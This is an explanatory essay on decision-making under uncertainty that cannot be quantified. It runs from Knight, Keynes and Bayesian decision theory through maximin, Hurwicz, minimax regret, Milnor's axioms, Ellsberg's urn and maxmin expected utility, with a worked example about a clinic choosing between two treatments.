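# Acting under uncertainty that cannot be quantified: rules for abstaining and hedging

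## Calculable risk and uncertainty without numbers

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when the result depends on facts the agent does not know. The standard advice is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. This works for a casino or a life insurer, but it is less helpful to a government preparing for a war or a doctor with a drug that very few people have taken, because nobody may be able to defend one probability over another. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after the American economist Frank Knight. Theorists have since proposed many rules for acting under it, some of which favour abstaining or hedging. Others have a serious argument that it makes no difference to how anyone should choose.

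### Where probabilities come from

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) set out to explain profit. A firm pays for labour and materials before it sells its product, so it is always betting on the future. But Knight argued that a firm earns no profit from bearing risks whose probabilities are known. Champagne makers, for example, lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, and they add the loss to the price as they add wages. An insurer can treat fire the same way by pooling many owners, though the owner of a single building cannot. Knight concluded that profit had to come from hazards that nobody can turn into a regular cost.

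Knight sorted probability judgements by their basis. For a perfect die, the basis is symmetry. The six faces are alike in every way that matters, so each has a one in six chance, and there is no need to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to check. For fire, the basis is statistics. No one can work out from first principles what share of a region's buildings will burn, so insurers count past fires, and the resulting figure describes the group rather than any particular house. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works has neither symmetry nor enough similar cases to count, so he does some calculations and forms what Knight called an estimate. He may feel 60% sure, but for Knight that 60% has only the form of a probability, with no basis on which anyone could measure it. In the following chapter, Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for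 the kind that cannot.

Knight admitted that the boundary is not sharp. No two buildings are alike, so fire tables already group unlike cases. Nothing is wholly unique either, and with a loose enough idea of similarity one could count factory extensions in general. He also noticed that one could get a number by counting how often the same person's judgements have turned out right across all sorts of situations. He thought business people do this informally all the time when they decide whom to trust with a decision. So Knightian uncertainty is probably best read as a matter of degree. On that reading, it exists when every available comparison class is too loose to justify a figure, though Knight offered no test for when a class is too loose.

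John Maynard Keynes reached a parallel view in *A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921) by treating probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational. On that view, there is no particular reason to expect every probability to have a number. If a thunderstorm breaks over someone out for a walk, the probability of getting home alive falls, but by no definite amount. Sometimes probabilities cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high and the clouds are black, Keynes thought, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not, and the walker may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

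Keynes denied that the probability has a numerical value that the walker merely doesn't know. If the walker looks up the statistics on deaths by lightning, he gets a new probability, relative to new evidence, rather than discovering the old one. Keynes also discussed a legal case about a woman who, through someone else's breach of duty, lost her chance to compete as one of fifty contenders. The court could put a figure on that chance (twelve-fiftieths of the value of the prize) only by ignoring its knowledge that she had come top of her district.

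In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) says that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain. His examples of uncertainty are the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, about which he writes, "We simply do not know." He adds that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation.

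### Expected value and the Bayesian reply

The calculation needs a decision table with a row for each option, a column for each state the world might be in, and, in each cell, the option's payoff in that state. Payoffs are measured in utility, a scale of how much the agent values an outcome. Here is one for the walker, with invented numbers.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
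| Leave it at home | 0 | 8 |

The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state. In symbols, if p(s) is the probability of state s and f(s) is what option f pays there,

E_p(f) = Σ p(s) · f(s), summed over all the states s.

If the chance of rain is 25%, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.75 × 8 = 6, which is more than the 5 from taking it. At 50%, leaving it is worth only 4, so the walker should take it. The two choices are worth the same at 37.5%. If Keynes is right and the walker cannot say whether the chance of rain is above or below 37.5%, the formula gives no answer.

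Bayesians hold that a rational agent's beliefs always form a single probability distribution. They reply that the walker does have a number, because he will either take the umbrella or leave it. The argument goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), he said that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and suspected that nobody else could either, since people agree so little about them. He proposed measuring belief by what a person is prepared to do.

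His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone half a mile off across the fields. How far would he walk to ask? Let r be the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, c(d) the cost of a detour of length d, and p his confidence in the road. Carrying on without asking is worth pr + (1 − p)w. Asking always puts him on the right road, so it is worth r − c(d). At the longest detour he would just accept, the two are equal, which gives

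p = 1 − c(d)/(r − w).

If the right destination is worth 10 units more to a traveler than the wrong one, and he would give up at most 2 units to make a detour, we can infer, without any introspection on his part, that he is 80% confident.

Ramsey then generalised the method. Suppose an agent finds a sure outcome worth α exactly as good as a gamble that yields β if some proposition is true and γ if it is false. His degree of belief in the proposition is then (α − γ)/(β − γ). Ramsey showed that these degrees of belief obey the laws of probability if the agent's preferences are consistent. If they are inconsistent, a bettor can make a "book" against him, a set of bets on which he loses whatever happens. For example, someone who will pay 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains, and 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 if it stays dry, will buy both for 1.2 and get back exactly 1.

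Ramsey allowed a person to start with any expectations about a ball drawn from an urn, as long as they were consistent. The claim is only that the person has some number, and that it guides his choices as a measured frequency would. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at the sure-loss argument independently. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the theory its classic form in 1954. He started from states, consequences, and "acts" that assign a consequence to every state, and he assumed only that the agent has preferences among acts. His main theorem, as summarised in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018), is that any preferences that satisfy certain postulates determine a probability distribution over the states. The agent then chooses as if maximising expected value under that distribution.

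If this is right, the manufacturer's 60% enters the calculation in the same way as the die's one in six. Bewley (2002) rejects this conclusion, but writes in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* that for Bayesian decision theory, Knight's distinction "has no interesting consequences". Knight himself conceded part of the point, writing that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would in practice have to bet as though the chances were even.

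### The premise the critics reject

Savage's theorem is valid, so critics have to reject one of its postulates. They usually choose completeness, the assumption that for any two options, the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Ramsey builds the same assumption into his definition of belief, which requires that there always be some sure amount the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble.

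Without completeness, the threat of a Dutch book is a much weaker reason to assign precise probabilities. Suppose an agent will pay up to 0.2 for a ticket worth 1 if some event happens, will sell such a ticket only for 0.9 or more, and otherwise declines to trade. By the same reasoning, she will pay at most 0.1 for a ticket on the opposite outcome and will sell one only for 0.8 or more. A bettor who sells her both tickets collects at most 0.3 and must pay out 1. One who buys both from her pays at least 1.7 and gets back 1. Nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against her, even though her prices do not determine a single probability.

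Bewley sees no normative case for requiring complete preferences where probabilities are unknown. He also points out that people who share the same goals and information often disagree about what to do, which is odd on the Bayesian view. If each had a definite probability and the two numbers differed, both should see a profitable bet to make with the other, but such bets are rare outside casinos and racetracks. A Bayesian can answer that each suspects the other of knowing something, though Bewley finds this hard to reconcile with how fond people are of their own decisions. The philosopher Mark Kaplan goes further in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), arguing that someone who fills in every missing preference fails to give the evidence its due. Completeness is therefore, in his view, the wrong ideal even for an agent with unlimited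 powers of reasoning.

Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that some theories keep the completeness postulate but drop a different one to account for the common preference for urns of known composition, which Daniel Ellsberg made famous.

Giving up completeness only makes sense if indecision differs from indifference. In both cases the agent prefers neither option, but an indifferent agent has concluded that the two are equally good, while an undecided agent has reached no conclusion. The small-improvement test is the standard way to tell them apart. Suppose the walker has no preference between taking the umbrella and leaving it, and someone offers him a slightly lighter one. If he was indifferent, he should now take the lighter umbrella, because the improvement breaks the tie. If he still has no preference between taking it and going without, he was undecided.

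How much the test proves is less clear. Bewley favours allowing incomplete preferences but doubts that choices can reveal them, because a person who has picked one option over another either will or will not accept a small bribe to switch, and an observer sees nothing more. The *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s article claims the opposite, that insensitivity to small improvements is how incomplete preference differs from indifference in behaviour. The two do look the same in a single forced choice. A longer record could separate them, for instance if the walker leaves the lighter umbrella at home on one day and takes the heavier one on another in the same conditions. But a Bayesian can always attribute that to carelessness or a change of mind.

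The test also assumes that anything better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) worked out the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal incompleteness. Ruth Chang, whose version Rabinowicz discusses, concludes instead that the two items are comparable but "on a par", which is neither better, worse nor equal. For decisions, it is probably enough to accept the more modest reading that an agent sometimes lacks a preference between two options and a small sweetener does not create one.

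### Sets of probabilities

Bewley's theorem shows that if we drop completeness but keep the other main assumptions, an agent's preferences determine a set of probability distributions. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Philosophers call this a credal set, and it contains every distribution that the agent's evidence leaves open. It can be pictured as a committee in which each member holds precise opinions and no member outranks the rest.

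An option now has a range of expected values. The smallest is its lower expectation and the largest its upper expectation:

lower E(f) = min E_p(f) and upper E(f) = max E_p(f), taken over all p in the credal set.

If the set has no smallest or largest value, mathematicians use the limiting one. Suppose the walker's evidence leaves open any chance of rain from 20% to 60%. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, so its lowest and highest expected values are both 5. Leaving it has an expected value of 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 if the chance of rain is 60%, and 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 if the chance is 20%.

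These two figures summarise the set but lose some of its content. Rain ranges from 20% to 60% and dry weather from 40% to 80%, but the intervals do not show that a committee member who puts rain at 20% must put dry weather at 80%. What the set means also depends on the case. In some cases the agent does not know the correct probability, while in others, such as Keynes's war, it is doubtful that one exists.

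### A clinic with two treatments

The proposed rules can lead to different choices even in a simple case. Suppose a clinic has an old treatment that cures 50% of patients and a new one that cures somewhere between 20% and 90%. The clinic has no reason to favour one part of that range over another, but also no reason to treat all parts as equally likely. Let a cured patient count as 1 unit of utility and an uncured patient as 0, so that the average payoff per patient equals the cure rate.

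| | New treatment cures 20% | New treatment cures 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Give the old treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Give the new treatment | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The table shows only the lowest and highest cure rates, but every rate in between is also a state. The credal set contains every distribution over these rates. The old treatment's lower and upper expectations are both 0.5, while the new treatment's are 0.2 and 0.9.

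The clinic knows the probabilities of the old treatment's outcomes, so it faces risk. It can list the new treatment's outcomes but has no single probability for each, which economists call ambiguity. If the new treatment also has a side effect that no one has thought of, the table is missing a column, which is called unawareness. A credal set does not help with unawareness because it assigns probabilities only to listed states.

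Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty differently. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself and would remain even for someone who understood the process perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that more data could in principle supply. Uncertainty about whether the next patient on the old treatment will recover is aleatoric, while uncertainty about the new treatment's cure rate is epistemic. In the clinic, this division looks a lot like Knight's.

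In other cases, the machine-learning distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not match Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. The machine-learning terms describe the source of an uncertainty, while Knight asked whether anyone can justify a number for it. A fair coin that has already landed under a cup leaves only epistemic uncertainty, yet anyone can put the chance of heads at a half. Engineers often measure epistemic uncertainty by placing a probability distribution over a model's parameters, but this requires the weighting that the clinic lacks. People also cannot always collect the missing data before they must choose. In 1937, for example, nobody could sample the copper price of 1957. Unawareness fits neither machine-learning category well, because a model has no spread of predictions for an outcome it cannot represent.

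Besides backing the new treatment, the clinic can abstain or hedge. Abstaining may mean keeping every patient on the old treatment, postponing the choice until a trial reports, or declining to answer a patient who asks which treatment works better. The clinic is still making a choice when it abstains, because staying with the old treatment is one of the rows in the table, and patients go on being cured or not cured while the trial runs. Hedging means mixing or dividing between the options so that no single state is ruinous. If the clinic gives each treatment to half of its patients, its overall cure rate will lie between 35% and 70%, a narrower range than the new treatment's alone. A doctor who is asked how well the new treatment works can also hedge, by saying "somewhere between 20% and 90%".

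## Rules that use no probabilities

An agent who cannot defend any probabilities can still compare the payoffs in a decision table. By the early 1950s, statisticians and economists had four main rules for doing this. None requires the agent to judge how likely the states are, although one assigns them equal probabilities. The rules lead to different choices even in the clinic example, if we suppose for now that the clinic must give every patient the same treatment.

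### Four ways to score an option

Maximin selects the option whose worst payoff is highest. The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Statisticians usually call it minimax because Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, worked with losses instead of payoffs. The old treatment cures 50% of patients in every state, while the new one might cure only 20%, so under maximin the clinic keeps the old one.

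The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that looks at the best case as well. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a blog post on the rule and its history, he first put it in its usual form in February 1951, in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an American economics research group. The agent picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

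α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff).

When α is 0, this rule is maximin. The new treatment scores 0.9α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.2 + 0.7α, which is more than the old treatment's 0.5 when α is above 3/7 (about 43%). An agent who doesn't know her own α can find it by imagining an option that yields 1 in one state and 0 in another. That option scores α, so her α is the guaranteed value she finds equally good. If she settles on 3/8, she should keep the old treatment, because 3/8 is below 3/7.

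Laplace's rule assigns every state the same probability and then maximises expected value. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, traces the idea of equal probabilities to a 1774 memoir by Pierre-Simon Laplace, though other writers credit Jacob Bernoulli, who died in 1705. If the clinic treats all cure rates from 20% to 90% as equally likely, the new treatment has an average cure rate of 55%, and the clinic should adopt it.

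Leonard Savage proposed the fourth rule, minimax regret, in a 1951 article about Wald's book, three years before he published his Bayesian theory. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the payoff of the best option in that state. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | New treatment cures 20% | New treatment cures 90% | Largest regret |
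|---|---|---|---|
| Give the old treatment | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Give the new treatment | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Cure rates between the two extremes never produce a larger regret than these, so under this rule the clinic should adopt the new treatment, or split its patients between the two treatments if it can. Minimax regret and equal weights pick the same option here, as they always do when there are only two options and two states. For example, if option A is ahead by 0.3 in one state and option B is ahead by 0.4 in the other, B has both the smaller maximum regret and the higher average. With a third option or a third state, the two rules can pick different options.

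### Small tables that cause trouble

Critics of maximin like to point to a table such as this one.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 0 | 100 |

Maximin selects a safe option that yields 1 in both states over a risky one that yields 0 in state 1 and 100 in state 2. It would still do so if the 1s shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million, so the agent would give up any chance of an enormous gain to avoid a trivial loss. Maximin's choice can also change when the same bonus is added to both options in one state. With an extra 5 in state 1, the payoffs become (6, 1) for the safe option and (5, 100) for the risky one. The worst cases are now 1 and 5, so maximin selects the risky option, even though the difference between the options in each state is the same as before.

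Hurwicz's rule selects the risky option in the original table for any α above 1%, but it ignores everything between an option's best and worst payoffs. Suppose there are 100 states, and one option pays 0 in the first state and 1 in the other 99, while a second option pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the rest. Both score α, so the rule ranks them equally. Critics think the first option is obviously better. Hurwicz could answer that this judgment assumes the true state is more likely to be one of the 99 than to be the first, and that an agent in complete ignorance has no grounds for assuming so, since she could just as well have described the 99 as a single state.

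Equal weights do count the 99 states separately, so the result depends on how the agent lists them. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and she knows only that the balls may be red, blue or yellow. If she lists the states as "red" and "not red", the ticket is worth 1/2. If she lists the three colours, it is worth 1/3. She should therefore refuse a sure 0.4 for the ticket if she uses the first list, but accept it if she uses the second.

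The clinic has the same problem. It could describe the new treatment by the number of patients it must treat for each cure, which runs from about 1.1 (at a 90% cure rate) to 5 (at 20%). This covers the same possibilities. But if the clinic spreads its weight evenly over that range, the average cure rate is about 39% instead of 55%, and it should keep the old treatment.

Minimax regret has trouble with added options. In the table below, the agent first chooses between A and B, and then C becomes available.

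| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 0 | – | 8 |

Without C, the rule selects B. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 1 from 6 to 12, so B's regret there rises from 4 to 10, and the rule now selects A. The agent doesn't take C, but its presence changes her choice between A and B. If only A and C are available, their largest regrets are 6 and 3, so the rule selects C. The rule therefore selects A when all three options are available, even though it rejects A when the only alternative is B or C.

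Trying to repair the rule by calculating regret for only two options at a time can produce a cycle. Take three options that pay (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10) across three states. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, so there is no best option.

### Milnor's axioms

The counterexamples to these four rules don't show whether a fifth rule could avoid them all. The mathematician Milnor (1951) addressed this question in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, by listing ten properties that seem desirable in a rule and working out which rules have them. Milnor published a version in 1954 as a chapter of the book *Decision Processes*.

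| Axiom | What it requires | Rules that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the options, without cycles | None |
| Symmetry | Relabelling the options or the states changes nothing | None |
| Strong domination | An option that is better in every state ranks higher | None |
| Continuity | If one option ranks higher in a series of tables whose payoffs approach a limit, the other does not rank higher at the limit | None |
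| Linearity | Changing the zero point or unit of the utility scale changes nothing | None |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option does not change how the others rank | Minimax regret |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state changes nothing | Maximin, Hurwicz |
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs changes nothing | Equal weights |
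| Convexity | If two options tie, tossing a coin between them is no worse than either | Hurwicz |
| Special row adjunction | Adding an option that is no better than an existing one in any state does not change how the others rank | None |

Hurwicz's rule violates convexity whenever α is above 0. If α is 3/4, the options (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both score 3/4. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected payoff of 1/2 in each of the first two states and 0 in the third, so it scores 3/8. A defender can say that an optimist enjoys looking forward to the best case, and the coin toss makes that case less good. This reply seems weak, because the toss can only give her one of two options she considers equally good.

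Suppes (1955), in a review of *Decision Processes*, highlighted Milnor's finding that each of the four rules violates at least one of the ten axioms. Milnor proved that equal weighting is the only rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity. Equal weighting violates column duplication, so no rule can satisfy all ten.

A short calculation shows where the conflict comes from. By symmetry, the agent must be indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we split the second state in two, column duplication requires her to be indifferent between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Under column linearity only the differences between payoffs matter, so a trade that costs 1 in the first state and gains 1 in each of the others never makes an option better or worse. By symmetry, the same is true whichever state bears the cost. Now start from (0, 0, 0) and make the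 trade three times, putting the cost on each state in turn. The payoffs go to (−1, 1, 1), then (0, 0, 2), then (1, 1, 1). She should be indifferent between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), even though the second is better in every state. (Row adjunction allows us to compare all these options in a single table.)

Someone who gives up column linearity can keep column duplication, as maximin and Hurwicz's rule do. But then payoffs between an option's best and worst no longer affect the ranking, which caused the trouble in the table with 100 states. Hurwicz proved a result of this kind in 1951 and later refined it with the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simple version of the argument. Again, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) tie. By symmetry, (1, 0, 0) also ties with (0, 0, 1), so (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) must tie with each other.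 If x is between 0 and 1, then (0, x, 1) is no worse than (0, 0, 1) and no better than (0, 1, 1), so it ties with both.

The tie between (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) is hard to accept because the first option is at least as good in every state and better in one. Milnor's domination axiom allows the tie because it covers only options that are better in every state. Gustafsson strengthens the axiom to cover such cases. He proves that if a rule satisfies the stronger axiom, transitivity and symmetry, and adding options never changes its ranking of the existing ones, then it must be sensitive to how the agent divides up the states. He concludes that the standard objection to Laplace's rule is too strong, because it would also rule out every plausible rival.

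Defenders of maximin can discard dominated options before applying the rule. But then (0, 0, 1) ties with (1, 0, 0) only if (0, 1, 1) is unavailable, so the repaired rule has the same kind of fault as minimax regret.

How far this helps equal weights is less clear. Gustafsson's proof means that critics can no longer claim to have a better rule, but the clinic still has to decide between 55% and 39%. To pick the description under which the states seem equally likely, as a defender might suggest, the clinic would already need a view about probabilities. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct only when some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He admits that this would probably produce an enormous number of states, and he leaves the problem open.

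### Opponents and ruin

Maximin, the worst-case rule, makes the most sense when an opponent chooses the state. In their summer school slides, *Decision Making under Weakly Structured Information*, Jansen and Rodemann (2026) show that the worst-case rule is optimal if an all-knowing and all-powerful antagonist picks the state, and that the best-case rule is optimal if an equally powerful supporter does. Opponents with less knowledge and power can justify similar caution. A bank that wants to keep burglars out should worry more about its weakest door than about the average strength of its doors, because burglars who study the building will go to the weakest one.

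Nature is not an opponent in this sense, since the clinic's decision to use the new treatment does not lower its cure rate. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's caution also gives the other a reason to be cautious, which does not happen between a clinic and a disease.

The other common defence of maximin is that it avoids ruin, but many examples of ruin support other rules as well. Suppose an agent can have a sure 50 or take an option that pays −1,000 in one state and 60 in the other. Maximin selects the sure 50, but so do equal weights and minimax regret, and so does Hurwicz's rule unless α is above about 0.99. A better test is a choice between a sure 0 and an option that pays −1,000 in one state and 5,000 in the other. Maximin rejects the gamble, but equal weights and minimax regret select it, as does Hurwicz's rule when α is above 1/6.

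The critic replies that the payoffs are in utility, so the −1,000 should already include everything bad about ruin, such as the loss of all later opportunities. If the agent still refuses the gamble, perhaps she has written down the wrong number. A defender can answer that the utilities measure how bad ruin is, but not how much weight to give the state in which it happens, and that she can be sure only of a minimum payoff. This answer is probably most convincing when someone has promised a minimum to other people, as an engineer does when certifying a bridge. It is less convincing for the clinic, which may give up as much as 0.4 per patient to protect against a loss of 0.3.

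Maximin also needs less information than the other rules. It compares only worst outcomes, so the agent can apply it if she can rank the outcomes from best to worst. The other rules require her to say how much better one outcome is than another, except for Hurwicz's rule when α is 0 or 1.

### Should an unchosen option matter?

An extra option can reasonably change a choice if it gives the agent information about the state of the world. In a well-known textbook example, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak and orders the salmon. When the waiter adds that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, he switches to steak. He hates snails and frogs' legs, but a kitchen that serves them can probably be trusted to cook a good steak. This reasoning does not justify the change of choice under minimax regret, because C gave the agent no information about which state was true.

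Defenders of minimax regret must make the stronger claim that what an agent could have had matters in its own right. Suppose a third drug becomes available whose cure rate falls steadily from 70% if the new treatment cures 20% of patients to 30% if the new treatment cures 90%. The largest regrets are now 0.4 for the old treatment, 0.5 for the new one and 0.6 for the third drug. Under minimax regret, the clinic should therefore go back to the old treatment, even though it will not use the third drug.

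A clinic that has to answer to its patients might accept this. Before the third drug became available, patients who did badly on the new treatment could complain only that the old one would have cured 50%. Now they can point to a drug that would have cured 70%, so they have a stronger complaint if the clinic chooses the new treatment and turns out to be wrong. On this view, the extra option changes the consequences of choosing the others, so responding to it is not irrational.

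But if complaints or feelings of regret are among the consequences, the clinic could include them in its payoffs. The longer menu would then produce a different table, which an ordinary rule could handle without breaking row adjunction. Minimax regret also assumes that differences in utility measure regret. The statistician Herman Chernoff questioned this in 1954, seeing no clear reason why falling from 5 to 3 should be as regrettable as falling from 11 to 9. He also considered the effect of unchosen options a very serious objection. The case for minimax regret is therefore strongest when the agent has to answer for missed opportunities. If she cares only about how many patients recover, it is hard to see why a drug she will not use should change her choice between the other two.

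All four rules also assume that the agent knows nothing about which states are more plausible. If a small pilot study made cure rates below 30% look doubtful, the clinic would no longer want to treat every state alike, so Milnor's symmetry axiom would be inappropriate. Hurwicz suggested that an agent with partial knowledge should rule out the probability distributions she can and treat the rest as if they were the states. Applying maximin to them gives maxmin expected utility, which Hill describes as one of the earliest economic theories of choice with a set of probabilities.

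## Rules that use a set of probabilities

An agent who cannot settle on one probability distribution can often still rule many out. Theorists usually test rules for such cases on an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are each blue or yellow, and the agent doesn't know how many are blue. (Ellsberg's paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, has black balls where later writers have blue ones.) Someone draws a ball at random, and the agent bets on its colour. In the table below, winning is worth 6 and losing 0.

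| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| On blue | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| On red or yellow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| On blue or yellow | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The credal set contains every distribution that gives red a chance of one third. Blue can have any chance from 0 to two thirds, and yellow has the rest.

### Two choices that fit no probability

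Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on blue or yellow than on red or yellow. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Then:

- Preferring red to blue requires r > b.
- Preferring blue or yellow to red or yellow requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r.

No probabilities satisfy both conditions, so these people are not maximising expected value under any distribution. They also violate Milnor's column linearity, because the last two bets are the first two with 6 added in the yellow column. Savage's version, the sure-thing principle, requires that a choice between two options not depend on states in which they pay the same.

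The four rules that use no probabilities do not explain the pattern. If the agent treats the colours as the states, every bet has a worst payoff of 0 and a best payoff of 6, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank all the bets equally. Equal weights and minimax regret rank the two bets within each pair equally.

Ellsberg also described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most of the people he asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but whichever colour they bet on, they preferred to draw from the urn with the known ratio. Many still preferred it when only 49 of its 100 balls were winners. This contradicts Knight's guess that people would treat the unknown ratio as even.

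Ellsberg's evidence was informal, since he mostly put hypothetical questions to colleagues. He was impressed that many of them stuck to their choices after he showed them the conflict with the axioms. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed the axioms, but Savage wanted to keep violating his own postulate when Ellsberg last tested him.

### How common the pattern is

*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) calls the dislike of ambiguity ubiquitous in the real world. *How much ambiguity aversion?* (Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, 2012) reviews earlier experiments with the three-colour urn and reports that they have generally confirmed Ellsberg's prediction, but that the results change with the set-up. In some studies, most people prefer the ambiguous bet when they stand to lose money instead of winning it. Aversion is stronger when the known chance of winning is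 moderate or high, and when people see the ambiguous bet next to one with known probabilities.

Binmore and colleagues then ran their own experiment, using decks of cards with black and white in place of blue and yellow. They varied the chance of red to find two points for each person: r₁, where the person values bets on red and on black equally, and r₂, where the person values bets against red and against black equally. They asked three questions to place each point in one of eight intervals between 0 and 1/2.

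The theories predict different values for these points. Anyone who uses a single probability distribution should have r₁ = r₂, and both should be 1/3 if that person gives black and white equal weight. Someone who considers only the worst possible deck should have r₁ = 0, because there may be no black cards, and r₂ = 1/2. Hurwicz's rule, applied to the range of possible chances of winning, allows anything in between. For example, with a weight of α = 0.4 on the best case, r₁ is 2/7 (about 29%) and r₂ is 3/8 (37.5%).

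To the experimenters' surprise, equal weighting predicted behaviour substantially better than its rivals, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. But their criterion for equal weighting was fairly loose. They classified people as equal weighters if their two points both lay between 2/7 and 3/8, which includes people who follow Hurwicz's rule with α from 0.4 to 0.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence against strong ambiguity aversion than against mild aversion.

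*Ambiguity Attitudes, Framing, and Consistency*, by Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues, reports a related experiment in which switching from gains to losses made very little difference, contrary to most other studies. In the experiment, 28% of subjects chose very inconsistently, and about as many were highly consistent. The inconsistent subjects sought out ambiguity much more often, so some of what looks like a taste for ambiguity may be noise.

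Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a different explanation in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet usually expects to gain from it, perhaps because he knows more or can influence the odds. People therefore learn to distrust bets whose odds another person could manipulate, and they may apply the same distrust to an urn. If the person offering the bets could fill the urn after hearing the agent's choice, he would leave out the blue balls when she bet on blue and the yellow ones when she bet on red or yellow. Both of the common choices would then maximise expected value.

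Suspicion of a rigged urn explains the common choices only if she treats the urn's contents as depending on her bet, which they don't in the experiment. If he filled the urn before she chose, she could have a single distribution over the ways he might have filled it, and the two-line proof would apply again. On this account, the common choices are a sensible habit applied to a situation it doesn't suit, and a theory of rational choice doesn't need to accommodate them.

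The urn example therefore doesn't show that rational agents should dislike ambiguity. But Ellsberg's colleagues understood the rules and had time to think, and some still saw no mistake in their choices. If they are reasonable, a theory needs a way to represent what they are doing. A credal set does this only if their beliefs are indeterminate. If each of them had a definite probability for blue but couldn't identify it accurately by introspection, the rational choice would still be the one that maximised expected value under that probability, and the common choices would still be mistakes.

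### Rules that rank every option

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility. Under this rule, the value of an option is its lower expectation:

V(f) = min E_p(f), taken over all p in the credal set.

The agent chooses the option with the highest V. In the urn example, the four bets have V values of 2, 0, 2 and 4, so she bets on red in the first choice and on blue or yellow in the second, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did.

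Gilboa and Schmeidler kept completeness but weakened independence. Under the usual form of independence, mixing two options with any third option in the same proportions never changes which of the two is better. They required this only when the third option gives the same outcome in every state. They also assumed that an agent who likes two options equally considers any mixture of them at least as good as either one. They derived a utility function and a set of probability distributions from preferences that satisfy these and some more routine axioms.

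Maxmin expected utility uses information about probabilities that plain maximin ignores. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, think it unreasonable to apply plain maximin when some probabilities are known. In the urn case, plain maximin ignores that a third of the balls are red. But if the credal set contains every distribution, as the clinic's does, the two rules agree, so the clinic again keeps the old treatment.

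Better evidence might not change the clinic's choice. Suppose a pilot study narrows the new treatment's average cure rate to between 45% and 90%. Switching would now risk a loss of at most 0.05 per patient for a possible gain of 0.4, but the clinic would still keep the old treatment under maxmin expected utility, because the rule compares options only by their lowest expected utility.

The weighted variant, which economists call α-maxmin, corrects this by applying Hurwicz's formula to expected values:

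V(f) = α × (upper expectation of f) + (1 − α) × (lower expectation of f).

After the pilot study, the new treatment is worth 0.45 + 0.45α, so the clinic should adopt it if α is above 1/9. Before the study, the threshold was 3/7. The formula assumes that the agent's attitude to ambiguity is a fixed number that applies to every option.

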